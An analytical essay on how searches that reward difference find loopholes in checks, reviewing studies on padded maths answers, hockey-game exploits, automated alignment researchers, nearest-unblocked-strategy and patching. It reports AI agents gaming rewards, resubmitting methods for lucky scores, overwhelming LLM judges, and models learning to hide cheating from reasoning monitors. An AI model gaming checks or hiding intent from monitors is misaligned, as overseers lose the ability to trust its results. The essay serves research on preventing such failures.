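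Hu and colleagues do not explain why their model did not exploit this. One possible reason is that a model that keeps writing after a correct answer might finish on a different answer or run out of space, a risk that doesn't matter if the answer is already wrong. The cap on the bonus may also have helped. The bonus stopped growing once a response scored 0.65 for difference in wording, and the trained model's responses averaged 0.70, so extra text would not have raised the bonus for many of them.

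Some indirect evidence suggests that the correct answers were not full of padding. Another language model ranked DIVER's responses against those of four other models, using criteria that included relevance and efficiency, and put DIVER first 76.4% of the time. However, the ranking measured overall quality, and the researchers did not look specifically for loopholes among the correct answers.

DIVER was also a fairly weak test of divergent search. Its responses were less varied in wording than those from training without a bonus, which scored 0.81. And a maths answer can easily be checked against a known correct value, unlike the safety of a robot.

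### Ways to score in a hockey game

The best comparison of searches with and without a rule for difference comes from Electronic Arts. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tested the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Human playtesters normally look for exploits, which are ways of scoring that take advantage of weaknesses in the goalie's behaviour. An exploit is a loophole because the game counts the goal, but the designers would not want players to score that way so reliably.

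The researchers trained an agent to control a single forward against the goalie, using the same controls as a human player. The agent earned rewards for scoring, and smaller ones for moving the puck closer to the goal and taking promising shots. They first ran this training 20 times with different random seeds and no reward for difference. Nine runs settled on a snap shot from the left side of the goal, and the other eleven on a backhand shot from the right.

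They then trained agents one after another. When an agent stopped improving, they let it score 100 goals and recorded its average shooting position and its most common type of shot. Later agents got no reward for a goal that used the same type of shot from within 2 metres of that position. The researchers recorded a strategy only if it scored at least 10% of the time, to avoid ruling out a good position because one agent had played badly from it.

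This search found both of the earlier strategies and eight more. When the researchers showed their first results to the development team, they learned that six of the strategies matched exploits that playtesters had already found. The exploits were still present because the game version was out of date. Ordinary training had found only two patterns, so it had probably missed at least four of the six.

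Twenty runs are enough to show that ordinary training strongly favours those two patterns, but not enough to rule out others. If 5% of runs led to some other strategy, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing none in 20 runs. The results are consistent with a rate of up to about 14%. Even at that rate, finding eight other strategies would take about 57 runs on average, and more if some came up repeatedly.

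The search for difference found fewer good strategies as it went on. In the longer of two experiments, the first 10 agents all passed the 10% mark, but only 9 of the next 20 and 3 of the last 11 did. Early agents tended to find the most effective ways to score, and the rule then forced later agents to look for something else.

The rule for difference also had loopholes. Some agents found ways to score without shooting. The program originally recorded a strategy only when the agent shot the puck, so it left these strategies off the list, and later agents could presumably have earned rewards for repeating them. Another agent shot from one of two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than 2 metres from its average position, so a later agent could copy them and still count as different.

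The study used only two random seeds for the search with the rule, and some strategies turned up with one seed but not the other. The method also cannot distinguish exploits from legitimate ways to score, so a person has to review each strategy. Six matched known exploits, but the others could be new exploits or legitimate strategies. Fuchs and colleagues keep the six secret to stop players from using them, so nobody outside the company can check whether ordinary training had found any of them.

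### A novelty requirement for AI safety researchers

In the fourth study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 research how to correct a specific fault in a small language model. One fault was sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth. Another was power seeking, which means taking harmful or secretive actions to gain an unnecessary advantage.

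Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on the model, and saw the results. A method's score combined its improvements on three to five benchmarks, and a pass/fail check disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions. Afterwards, the researchers tested the best methods with Petri, an auditing tool in which another AI invents scenarios and tries to provoke the fault over several turns of conversation. They did not use the audit to choose the methods, so it is an independent check on whether a high score reflects a real improvement.

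Without a requirement for novelty, the agents mostly used one approach for each fault. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer some responses over others. The researchers then repeated the search for these two faults with a novelty filter. Another language model searched the web for earlier work and rated how surprising each method was, from 1 to 100, and only methods rated above 60 went on to training. The agents could resubmit any number of times, but each rejection used up a turn.

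| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the winning method, without and with the filter | 39 and 64 | 42 and 66 |
| Benchmark score with the filter | Better | About the same |
| Independent audit with the filter | Worse, and only just better than the untrained model | Much safer |

The sycophancy result fits the claim about divergent search. The filter pushed the agents towards unusual methods, and they found one that did better on the benchmarks but did less to fix the underlying fault. But the power-seeking result counts against the claim, because an unusual method matched the usual one's score and was far safer in audits of one, three and five turns.

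There was only one search of each kind per fault, so these differences could easily be due to chance. In separate sycophancy experiments, Chen, Wen and Kirchner changed what resources the agents could use, and the best scores varied from 17.1% to 29.4% of the possible improvement. They warn that repeating a search with the same resources can change the result by more than changing the resources does.

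A directed search without a novelty filter can also produce the mismatch between scores and audits that appeared for sycophancy. When the researchers audited methods for deception, choosing them from different points in the rankings, one from the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. Lower is safer on this scale, and the untrained model scored 7.5. The winner's higher benchmark score did not correspond to any extra safety in the audit. In another experiment, agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Their best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but made the model worse on one of two other benchmarks that the agents had not worked on.

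The filter was also an indirect reward for difference. It compared each method with published research, not with methods the agents had already tried, so the agents could have kept submitting variations on one surprising idea. Once a method had passed 60, it earned nothing extra for being more surprising, and the agents were competing for the best benchmark score, as in any directed search.

This distinction matters for the most common type of cheating. The researchers identified cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods in the study, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Novelty search would discourage such repeats, but a filter based on published research might let the same method through every time. The researchers do not give a separate cheating rate for the searches with the filter, so it is unclear whether the filter made cheating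 more or less common.

### Number, variety and severity

The four studies differ in what they compared and what they measured:

| Study | Was there a search without the reward or rule for difference? | Did anyone count the loopholes? |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K answers | Not with the final-answer check | No |
| DIVER | Yes, but the study of gaming compared different bonuses | No |
| NHL 26 | Yes, 20 runs | In part, with six matches to known exploits |
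| Automated safety research | Yes, apparently one search per fault | No, but an audit tested the winning methods |

None of these experiments measured what share of accepted candidates were loopholes, with and without a reward for difference. Uniform sampling's advantage in the cell illustration came from that share. The hockey study comes closest, but it counted distinct strategies and could not measure how many were exploits. It supports the narrower conclusion that a search that rewards difference can find more kinds of loophole with a similar number of training runs.

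It could do this because the exploits differed in ways the search recorded. Two exploits that used the same shot from the same place would have counted as one, and ordinary training could have found either. The program initially had no entry for agents that scored without shooting, which shows how much the search depends on what it records.

The GSM8K result shows that rewarding difference does not always lead to a variety of loopholes. The responses varied widely because the irrelevant text could be about anything, but the trick was always the same. Once the model had learned to add text after the answer, it could easily keep producing different responses by changing that text, so there was little pressure to find another loophole. Robots that left the maze in the early novelty search experiments did much the same. A designer who looked only at the diversity scores could mistake the model's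 varied responses for a broad exploration of maths.

In both maths studies, the reward for difference also created a new incentive to cheat. The check already had the loophole, as the original argument assumes, but adding an irrelevant question to a correct answer gains nothing if only the answer is rewarded.

These studies show no sign that rewarding difference leads to more severe loopholes in general. The padded maths answers were a nuisance but still correct. In the hockey game, later strategies tended to score less often than earlier ones, so each additional exploit was probably less damaging. The sycophancy result is more worrying, because a developer who trusted the benchmarks would have chosen the method that did worse in the audit. For power seeking, the same filter led to a much safer method with no loss of score.

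## How the claim differs from the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem

The nearest-unblocked-strategy problem is an older reason AI safety researchers expect searches to find loopholes in hand-written rules. When designers forbid a bad option, the search may settle on the most similar option the rule doesn't cover. The claim about divergent search also predicts loopholes, but by a different mechanism and with different results after each repair.

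### Why a penalty may move the search only a short way

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the older argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanations of AI safety and other subjects. An AI ranks its options by some criterion, and option X ranks first. The programmers dislike X, so they add a penalty that they think covers everything of that kind. The AI then takes the best option that avoids the penalty. This may well be a close variant of X, because a variant that shares most of X's features probably shares most of what made X score highly.

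Yudkowsky's main example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When the programmers give it more computing power, it can consider more options and starts planning to give people heroin. They subtract 100 points for that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it looks into developing a new one. When they ban forcibly drugging people, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more ban, it goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Later it discovers that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, but by then it is too capable for the programmers to edit.

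Until the end of the story, the programmers can install the goal they choose, they see the AI's plans in time, and the AI lets them change its goals. Each ban also stops what it names. The problem recurs because the AI keeps gaining options that the programmers did not anticipate when they wrote the earlier bans.

Yudkowsky lists three preconditions:

- The AI pursues consequences, or runs some other search in which a variant of X can meet the criterion that originally promoted X.
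- The domain is too rich for anyone to be sure of having described all the relevant neighbours of X. In noughts and crosses, a designer could check every square.
- The designers have no exact definition of what they want. A chess program does have one, because the rules define a win, so its programmers don't need endless patches to say which positions count as winning.

In the comments, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that people are unlikely to build systems that maximise something and rule out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because the approach looks doomed. He may be right about advanced AI, but people who run evolutionary searches already do this. GenProg's search, for example, had a cap on processor time, which its programs got around by sleeping.

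### Two searches on the same line

The second and third preconditions apply to a divergent search as much as to any other. The two arguments differ on the first precondition, because it requires a ranking that still favours X's neighbours after the search has found X.

In a simple example, the options are the whole numbers from 0 to 100. Utility is 100 at 70 and falls by 1 for each step away from it, and a rule blocks everything from 65 to 75. A maximiser picks 64 or 76, each worth 94. A heavier penalty on the blocked numbers would make no difference, because neither 64 nor 76 incurs it.

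A novelty searcher now searches the same line under the same rule. Its archive holds 0, 40 and 64, and *k* = 1, so a number's score is its distance from the nearest archived number. We assume for now that the searcher can jump to any permitted number and that each pick joins the archive. The table compares it with a maximiser whose designer blocks each number after it is picked. Where options tie, the table shows one possible order.

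| Pick | Novelty searcher | Novelty score | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 76 |
| 3 | 82 | 18 | 63 |
| 4 | 52 | 12 | 77 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 62 |
| 6 | 30 | 10 | 78 |
| 7 | 91 | 9 | 61 |
| 8 | 76 | 6 | 79 |

The novelty searcher reaches 76 only when its coverage has become so fine that 6 is the highest score left. That score is the distance from 76 to 82 and does not depend on the peak at 70.

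Novelty search ranks the permitted options, but every pick changes the ranking. Once 100 is in the archive, 99 scores only 1. For the maximiser, finding 64 doesn't lower the value of 63.

This depends on the archive keeping what the designer forbids. Suppose the designer dislikes 100 and blocks 95 to 100. If 100 stays in the archive, the searcher moves on to 20, as before. If she restarts the search from the original archive, 94 has the best score, 30, so novelty search produces a near variant, just as the maximiser does. The same would happen if a program re-tested its archive after every patch and removed whatever failed.

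### What a designer should expect after each patch

With a maximiser, the next loophole should look much like the last one and score slightly lower, so the designer knows where to look. Searching there is easy on a line, where a blocked stretch has two neighbours. In a ten-dimensional grid, a blocked cube 11 steps wide has about 112 billion cells surrounding it, which gives some idea of what Yudkowsky means by a rich domain.

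If a novelty search keeps its archive, the next loophole should turn up where the archive has the fewest entries, and the last loophole is little help in predicting where that is. The designer may be surprised more often, but she learns about distant parts of the passing set much sooner. In the example, the maximiser would not pick 100 until its 49th or 50th turn, or pick 20 until its 70th.

With enough patches, the maximiser would also cover the whole line. Blocking each loophole as it appears turns a directed search into a slow search for difference, much like the hockey experiment in which later agents got no reward for repeating an earlier strategy. The maximiser would still try options in a different order, starting with the most valuable.

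Scattered loopholes are therefore weak evidence that a search rewards difference, because a maximiser can produce them too. If the line had a second peak at 20 worth 95, the maximiser would move there right after the first block, since 64 and 76 are each worth only 94.

Loopholes can also be far apart in behaviour space but work the same way. Yudkowsky imagines an early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons. A rule against that might lead it to throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reasons. The irrelevant text in the GSM8K answers was a similar case. A test of the two predictions would have to compare how the loopholes work as well as where they are in behaviour space.

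### When a search rewards quality and difference together

An algorithm that rewards both should produce both patterns. Suppose MAP-Elites divides the line into ten cells, 0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on, with 100 in the last cell, and eventually finds the best permitted number in each. Its archive then holds 64 and 76, the maximiser's two near variants, along with 9, 19, 29, 39, 49, 59, 80 and 90. If the designer blocks 64, 63 replaces it. She therefore has a small nearest-unblocked-strategy problem in each of the ten cells, although many of the cells may contain nothing she objects to.

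Neighbouring cells often hold related designs. Mouret and Clune consistently found that they could start almost anywhere in a finished map and vary the designs smoothly in any direction. If one cell's design depends on a loophole, the designs in the cells around it may well depend on versions of the same loophole, so removing that one design would achieve little.

Near variants also appear when the search doesn't prefer them, because offspring resemble their parents. Suppose the novelty searcher must breed from its original archive of 0, 40 and 64, and a mutation can move a number by at most 12. The only permitted number it can reach beyond the block is 76, which scores 12. The numbers 12, 28 and 52 tie with 76 for the best score within reach, so the searcher has a good chance of landing on one of the maximiser's choices. If mutations could move a number by at most 11, the block would keep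 the searcher from reaching any number from 76 to 100, good or bad.

Language models can make larger changes than random mutation, but systems that use them still tend to work in small steps. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaEvolve's mutations as "similar but slightly different programs". AlphaEvolve also produces new programs from some of its better-scoring ones, so the small edits and the selection by score should both favour near variants.

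Some of the cheating they observed came from checks that tested a condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, only at separate points. The speed sensor has the same weakness. Adding more points narrows the gaps between them, but a slightly altered function might still violate the condition inside those gaps.

One search that explicitly rewarded difference did produce a near variant after a patch. The GSM8K model switched from irrelevant text to superficially relevant text.

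### Learning from a list of patches

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has proposed treating patches as examples to learn from. An early post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its programmers add a patch that forbids breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and when they forbid breaking blue vases too, it breaks a red one. A robot that worked out what these patches had in common could stop breaking vases altogether.

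Those bans differ only in colour, so the pattern is easy to find. A harder list in the same post forbids breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people. Armstrong asked whether an AI could infer from this list that it shouldn't imprison small children, and left the question open. In a later comment he appears to say that he no longer really agrees with the post.

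He developed the idea further in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019). In his example, a robot crossing a grid loses 1 point for every turn before it reaches its goal. When its designers subtract 100 points for running over a baby, the robot avoids the baby but crushes some vases, which the designers also valued.

Armstrong proposes instead that the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people care about. From other labelled examples, it estimates that people value one object in six, each a tenth as much as a baby, so it loses about 1.7 points on average for crushing an unknown object. It also learns from the designers' past mistakes. If they have raised their estimate from one in twelve to one in nine and then to one in six, the robot can infer that one in six is probably still too low, and use one in three.

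In Armstrong's example, the robot's best route at one in six takes 9 turns and crushes two objects. Suppose there is also an 11-turn route that crushes one:

| Share of objects that people value | 9 turns, two objects | 11 turns, one object |
|---|---|---|
| One in six | −12.3 | −12.7 |
| One in three | −15.7 | −14.3 |

The robot takes the shorter route at one in six and the more careful one at one in three, and nobody had to name the object it spares.

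This improves on a list of bans but solves only part of the problem. The robot does well because someone gave it the right thing to be uncertain about, which is the share of objects that people value. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how an AI would discover a kind of harm that people had left out of both their estimate and their stated uncertainty. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was more of an aspiration. In his article, Yudkowsky doubts the whole approach because he thinks human values are too complex for a set of labelled bad examples to cover every relevant dimension.

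*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a study of language models that monitor an agent for cheating, provides a small test of how far a list of known exploits generalises. Two hand-written rules combined with a capable model caught every known exploit and raised one false alarm in 35. Both the rules and the model missed an unfamiliar exploit, a form of padding, even though the model usually described the action correctly. The study used one synthetic task and one unfamiliar exploit, so it shows that such a failure can happen, but not how common it is.

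Learning from patches should be harder when the search rewards difference, because the learner has to extrapolate further. A maximiser's next loophole will often resemble those already patched, as a blue vase resembles a white one, while a novelty search is more likely to go from the vase to the cat. But a varied list of patches also contains more information than a long run of vases, and a learner that could use it might need fewer examples. Armstrong's posts don't consider this kind of search, and both effects are inferences from how it works.

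### How patches have fared

Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height that its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but it occasionally also produced a tall tower that scored well without moving. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest, so a motionless tower would score nothing.

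Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, swinging the foot high into the air without jumping. The near-variant prediction fits this case well, since both cheats depend on height and the second only adds a fall.

William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each one with the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to prevent this, and the next results again had very low energy but broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Both loopholes exploited the same score, but Lehman and colleagues do not say whether the two were otherwise similar.

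These two cases are well known because the patches failed. The same collection includes several that seem to have worked:

| Case | What the search exploited | Later loophole reported after the first repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's walking creatures | They grew tall and fell over to gain speed | No |
| Sims's swimming and jumping creatures | Errors in the simulated physics | No |
| Cheney's soft robots | Coarse time steps that let tiny bodies sink into the ground and bounce | No |
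| Robots in the video game NERO | A bug that let them wiggle up walls | No |
| Ellefsen's food-choosing networks | The alternating order of food and poison | No |
| GenProg | Gaps in the tests and limits | Unclear, but repairs eventually worked |
| Krcah's jumping creatures | Height without movement | Yes |
| Punch's carbon structures | Atoms in the same place | Yes |
| Ofria's organisms | Fixed test inputs | Yes, but the second repair held |

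Without GenProg, the first repair failed in three of eight cases. This failure rate is unreliable because the collection favors surprising stories, which would inflate it, and researchers tend to stop looking once their results seem sensible, which would lower it. None of these searches explicitly rewarded difference, so they can't show whether such a reward makes the location of the next loophole more varied.

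Some repairs also create loopholes. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes Douglas Lenat on Eurisko, his program that designed fleets for a naval war game. Eurisko used warships as fuel tenders, which stayed behind the battle and could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers slowed these swaps. According to Lenat, their rule changes introduced more loopholes than they removed, such as letting a damaged ship sink itself to keep the rest of the fleet agile. A new rule in a game can change the value of every remaining option, whereas a patch on the line from 0 to 100 can only remove options.

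Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied repeated patching on a much larger scale. They built 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that had later closed known loopholes. Each round of training then worked as follows:

1. A language model reads the rules, the scoring criteria and all the patches so far, and writes six plans.
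2. A second model works out which actions each plan involves and what they lead to, and scores the result.
3. A plan that violates a patch earns nothing. A valid plan earns more the higher it ranks among the six, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
4. Every successful loophole becomes a written patch for the next round.

In 10 rounds, the trained model rediscovered an average of 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. Nobody had told it to look for them. Liu and colleagues then ran five of the systems for 100 rounds:

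| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The model found 219 loopholes in total, and the rule systems ended with 198 patches. The model kept finding new loopholes through all 100 rounds, so the patching was never clearly finished.

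The patches had some effect. Most of the best scores came early, and in four of the systems no plan passed in the last round. But each round probably contained only six plans, as in the shorter runs. If each plan still had a one-in-five chance of passing, all six would fail 26% of the time.

The later loopholes partly fit the near-variant prediction. Liu and colleagues report that late, low-scoring plans often kept the same mechanism, with wording adapted to the patches. The drug-patent patches were more varied, covering different legal means of keeping generic drugs from patients. The first dealt with repeated 30-month delays to a cheaper generic drug, later ones with paying a competitor to stay out of the market, and others with small reformulations that extend a monopoly.

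Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes by up to 20. This delayed the first loophole, but the model still recovered most of the historical ones. The reason may be that, as in the line example, a penalty of any size has no effect on a plan that never triggers it.

A language model wrote the patches, and many of them targeted the visible source of the points rather than the underlying mechanism, so better patches might have lasted longer. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues pooled loopholes found by several methods and closed the most common one in each of five rounds. Many loopholes from an evolutionary method had looked independent but quickly failed together as the patches accumulated, so one patch can sometimes close several loopholes.

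A patch doesn't always block the option it was written for, though Yudkowsky's argument assumes it does. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used language models to write extra tests for coding tasks whose existing tests accepted wrong fixes. A language-model judge classified 7 tasks as repaired, but running the new tests showed only 1 was. About 62% of the new tests rejected the correct fix. In a different set of tasks, Rajan kept only tests that accepted the correct fix and rejected the wrong one, and obtained such a test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. Each of these tests blocks a known wrong fix, though a search might still find another that passes.

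Two other projects from 2026 report more lasting success. During training for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs, which overwhelmed the language model that judged them. Adding one general style check stopped this and prevented further cheating in later experiments. The check applied to every task, so it probably left less room for close variants of the exploit than a ban on particular strings would have.

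*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using a separate agent to look for exploits in a language model's training environments. The developers patched what the agent found and reran it until it could find no exploits in any environment. That shows the patches held against this agent, but a more capable one might find more exploits. When Rajan replaced one attacking model with a stronger one, the share of tasks with a known exploit rose from 22% to 58%, with no change to the tests.

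## Whether changing the check closes the gap

Designers usually patch a check after a search has found a loophole. Other remedies act earlier or more broadly, by tightening the check during the run, letting it evolve, or adding a person or a second model that examines more than the check measures. Each remedy targets one premise of the argument about divergent search and can fail wherever the other premises still hold.

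### Criteria that tighten during a run

The lenient-then-strict variant that Gomes and colleagues developed is called progressive minimal criteria novelty search. It needs a fitness score as well as a novelty score. A candidate passes if its fitness is at least as high as the current criterion, and passing candidates then compete on novelty alone. The criterion starts at the lowest possible fitness, usually zero, so at first everything passes. In each generation *g* the program updates it:

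mc(g) = mc(g − 1) + S × max(0, v(g) − mc(g − 1))

Here v(g) is the fitness score at a chosen percentile of the current population, and S sets how fast the criterion moves. Gomes and colleagues used the median and S = 0.25. If the median fitness is 0.4 for two generations, the criterion rises from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.175. If the median later falls to 0.1, the criterion stays at 0.175 because it can only rise.

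One test of the progressive criterion used a simulated swarm of robots that had to share one charging station without letting any robot run out of energy, with 30 runs for each method. When the behaviour space recorded only the number of survivors and their average energy, the progressive criterion did about as well as plain novelty search. When it also recorded movement and distance from the station, plain novelty search mostly explored swarms that moved in new ways but ran out of energy, and the progressive criterion reached significantly higher fitness. The progressive criterion found the same broad range of behaviours but spent more time on those in which robots survived.

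This remedy tries to close the gap in the check with a stricter criterion, which accepts fewer candidates. It should work well against crude tricks. In the same task, directed search often got stuck on swarms in which one robot occupied the station while the rest died, or in which every robot barely moved to save energy. Both kinds of swarm score poorly, so a rising criterion would eventually exclude them.

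By contrast, a rising criterion favours a loophole that scores well. Suppose the designer in the corridor uses distance travelled as the fitness score and keeps the speed rule in force. Robots that respect the limit cannot get past 10 metres, but lunging robots reach 15. If the criterion is at 8 metres when the median reaches 15, it rises to 9.75 in one generation and to about 11.1 in the next. Robots that respect the limit can no longer pass, so every robot that passes from then on is in the gap.

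Tightening the safety limit can have a similar effect. In the earlier illustration, the passing set had 980 cells with intended candidates and 20 with loopholes. If a stricter limit rejects half of the intended candidates and none of the loopholes, the loopholes' share of the passing set rises from 2% to 3.9%. A candidate like the lunging robot, with readings of 0.5, would survive such a change.

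### Checks that evolve alongside the search

If the check stays fixed, the search has as long as it needs to find the gap. Sheth and colleagues propose overseers that evolve along with the system they watch. They suggest building safety constraints into methods like minimal criterion coevolution, in which mazes and the networks that solve them evolve together. Ideally, the check would change before the population could settle into a loophole. They offer this as a direction for research and report no experiments.

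Whether changing the check closes the gap depends largely on what the check must do to survive. Suppose the checks are a population of sensor schedules, each setting the ten moments at which the sensor reads a robot's speed. If a schedule can reproduce whenever at least one robot passes it, a schedule that reads once a second can persist indefinitely because lunging robots pass it, and those robots persist too. Each population meets its criterion with the other's help, so neither is under pressure to change.

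If schedules are instead selected for catching robots above 1 metre per second, one that takes readings halfway between the old ones will record 2.5 metres per second and do very well, because it collects information the old check lacked. Reading at random moments would also work against this robot, which spends three-quarters of its time above the limit. But a robot that broke the limit only 5% of the time would still have a 60% chance of passing ten random readings, so selection would favour shorter lunges. No schedule would catch a robot that walks into people at a speed below the limit.

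Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey similar dynamics in language models, where developers often retrain an evaluator as the model it scores improves. They worry most that the two will develop the same blind spots. They cite a system that trained a model and its internal evaluator together. The model's self-generated reward signals often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and the system still needed human preference data. They also cite work in which repeatedly refreshing a reward model reduced overoptimisation, but only with particular choices about how to update it and which data to carry over.

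Better monitoring can also lead models to hide their cheating. In another study that Wang and colleagues describe, a monitor that read a model's written reasoning caught cheating on coding tasks more effectively than one that saw only its actions. When the researchers made the monitor part of the training signal, models could learn to continue cheating without revealing their intention in their reasoning.

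One response is to train the evaluator adversarially against the current model's outputs, so that training keeps repairing its weak points. This does more to counter a shared error than routine retraining does. It still needs an outside source of truth about which outputs are bad because, as Moya and colleagues proved, the check's own verdicts cannot reveal hacks.

### Human selection

A person can reject a candidate without having written a rule against it. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) describes a system in which a user looks at the paths of 12 maze robots and picks the promising ones. The user then asks for ordinary offspring, a short novelty search that starts from the chosen robots, or a directed search towards the exit. Six people with experience of evolutionary algorithms each evolved five solutions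 to a medium maze and five to a hard one, for a total of 30 runs per maze, the same number as the automated methods had.

| Method | Average evaluations, medium maze | Average evaluations, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Human choices with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Directed search, scored on distance to the exit | 55,066 | Only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |
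| Directed search, scored on waypoints along the route | 22,594 | 26,954 |

Users needed about 30 choices and five to seven minutes per solution. They beat the directed search even though its waypoint score gave it the correct route through the maze, so their advantage probably came from more than seeing the way out. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people also noticed signs that are hard to put into a formula, such as a robot that doubles back on itself.

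With human selection, people could penalise candidates for being in the gap, which the search alone does not do. The maze results show that a few human choices can steer a search away from whole classes of behaviour, since far fewer robots ended up in dead ends. They don't show that people would steer it away from loopholes, because the experiment measured speed and had no safety rule to get around. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested studying whether combining human selection with this kind of search also makes its products safer, but did not test it.

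The users saw only about 360 robots (30 screens of 12), roughly 5% of those the program evaluated. The rest ran in the background. More screens would help only up to a point, because people tire. Woolley and Stanley cite a finding that sessions of interactive evolution typically last 10 to 20 generations.

The display also matters, because if it shows only the robot's route, a lunging robot's path is a straight line like a steady walker's, only longer. But the system placed the most novel candidates on the first page, so a robot that stopped at 15 metres would appear there, and that distance would expose it.

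To reduce the human workload, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of people's preferences to guide the search. That turns human judgement back into a computed score, which can have its own gap.

### Learned judgements of what is interesting

Novelty scores have a related weakness, because a candidate can be very different from its neighbours in ways nobody cares about. *OMNI* (2023) addresses the difficulty of defining, let alone measuring, ideas like "interesting" and "worthwhile" by asking a foundation model which tasks are worth learning next. Foundation models are large models trained on a great deal of human writing, including much about what people find interesting, so they may be able to apply the idea without a definition.

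*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds a second judgement after the system generates a task. The generating model cannot read the whole archive at once, so it sees a small batch of related tasks when it writes a new one. The program then finds the archived tasks most similar to the new one, and a model decides whether the new task is interesting compared with them. The paper likens this to a researcher who has an idea and then checks the literature. It also relies on the observation that judging a good solution is often easier for a model than producing one.

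These methods change the reward for difference, so they target the premises that loopholes look different and that the search rewards them for it. They would probably help with padding. A judge that read the maths model's responses could easily have dismissed the unrelated questions as pointless, and a reward model that rated whole responses did stop them.

But a loophole can be interesting. The robot that walked on its elbows is one of the most retold results in the field, and a model trained on human writing might well rate it highly. The lunging robot's new way of covering ground is also interesting. A judge would need a separate question about safety, and data on the robot's speed between readings to answer it usefully.

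Sheth and colleagues raise a different objection, that a model of interestingness is itself a proxy and may not match human values. A search guided by one could produce work that is novel but misleading or repetitive. The judge can also be manipulated. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which text inserted into a response steered language-model judges towards the verdict an attacker wanted. The attackers were researchers, but a search that keeps whatever the judge approves could find similar text by trial and error.

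### A second agent that inspects passing programs

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that adds a review after the check. A coding agent writes a program and an evaluator scores it. A separate agent then reads the code and decides whether the program solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper bars programs flagged as exploits from becoming parents, much as DIVER barred wrong answers from earning a bonus.

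The task was to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best human result was 2.634. The researchers ran each condition twice with the same token budget and varied whether the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts.

| Model that wrote the programs | Database of past attempts? | Programs flagged | Best score with inspection | Best score without inspection |
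|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without inspection, the stronger model's highest raw score was more than 10 billion. This is impossible, because the circles' total area cannot exceed 1, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. For the last column, the researchers discarded every score above 3.

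The stronger model's best scores were never higher with inspection than without it, even though the cheating programs stayed in the pool of possible parents when there was no inspection. These scores don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' conclusion that inspection improved that model's search. The weaker model produced no flagged programs, and its scores were lower with inspection, which used up tokens. With two runs per condition, small differences mean little either way.

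There is more reason to have an agent inspect the code where no theorem gives an upper limit. Even with the cap of 3 here, a program that reached 2.7 by cheating would have passed and looked like a record, and an inspector might have caught it.

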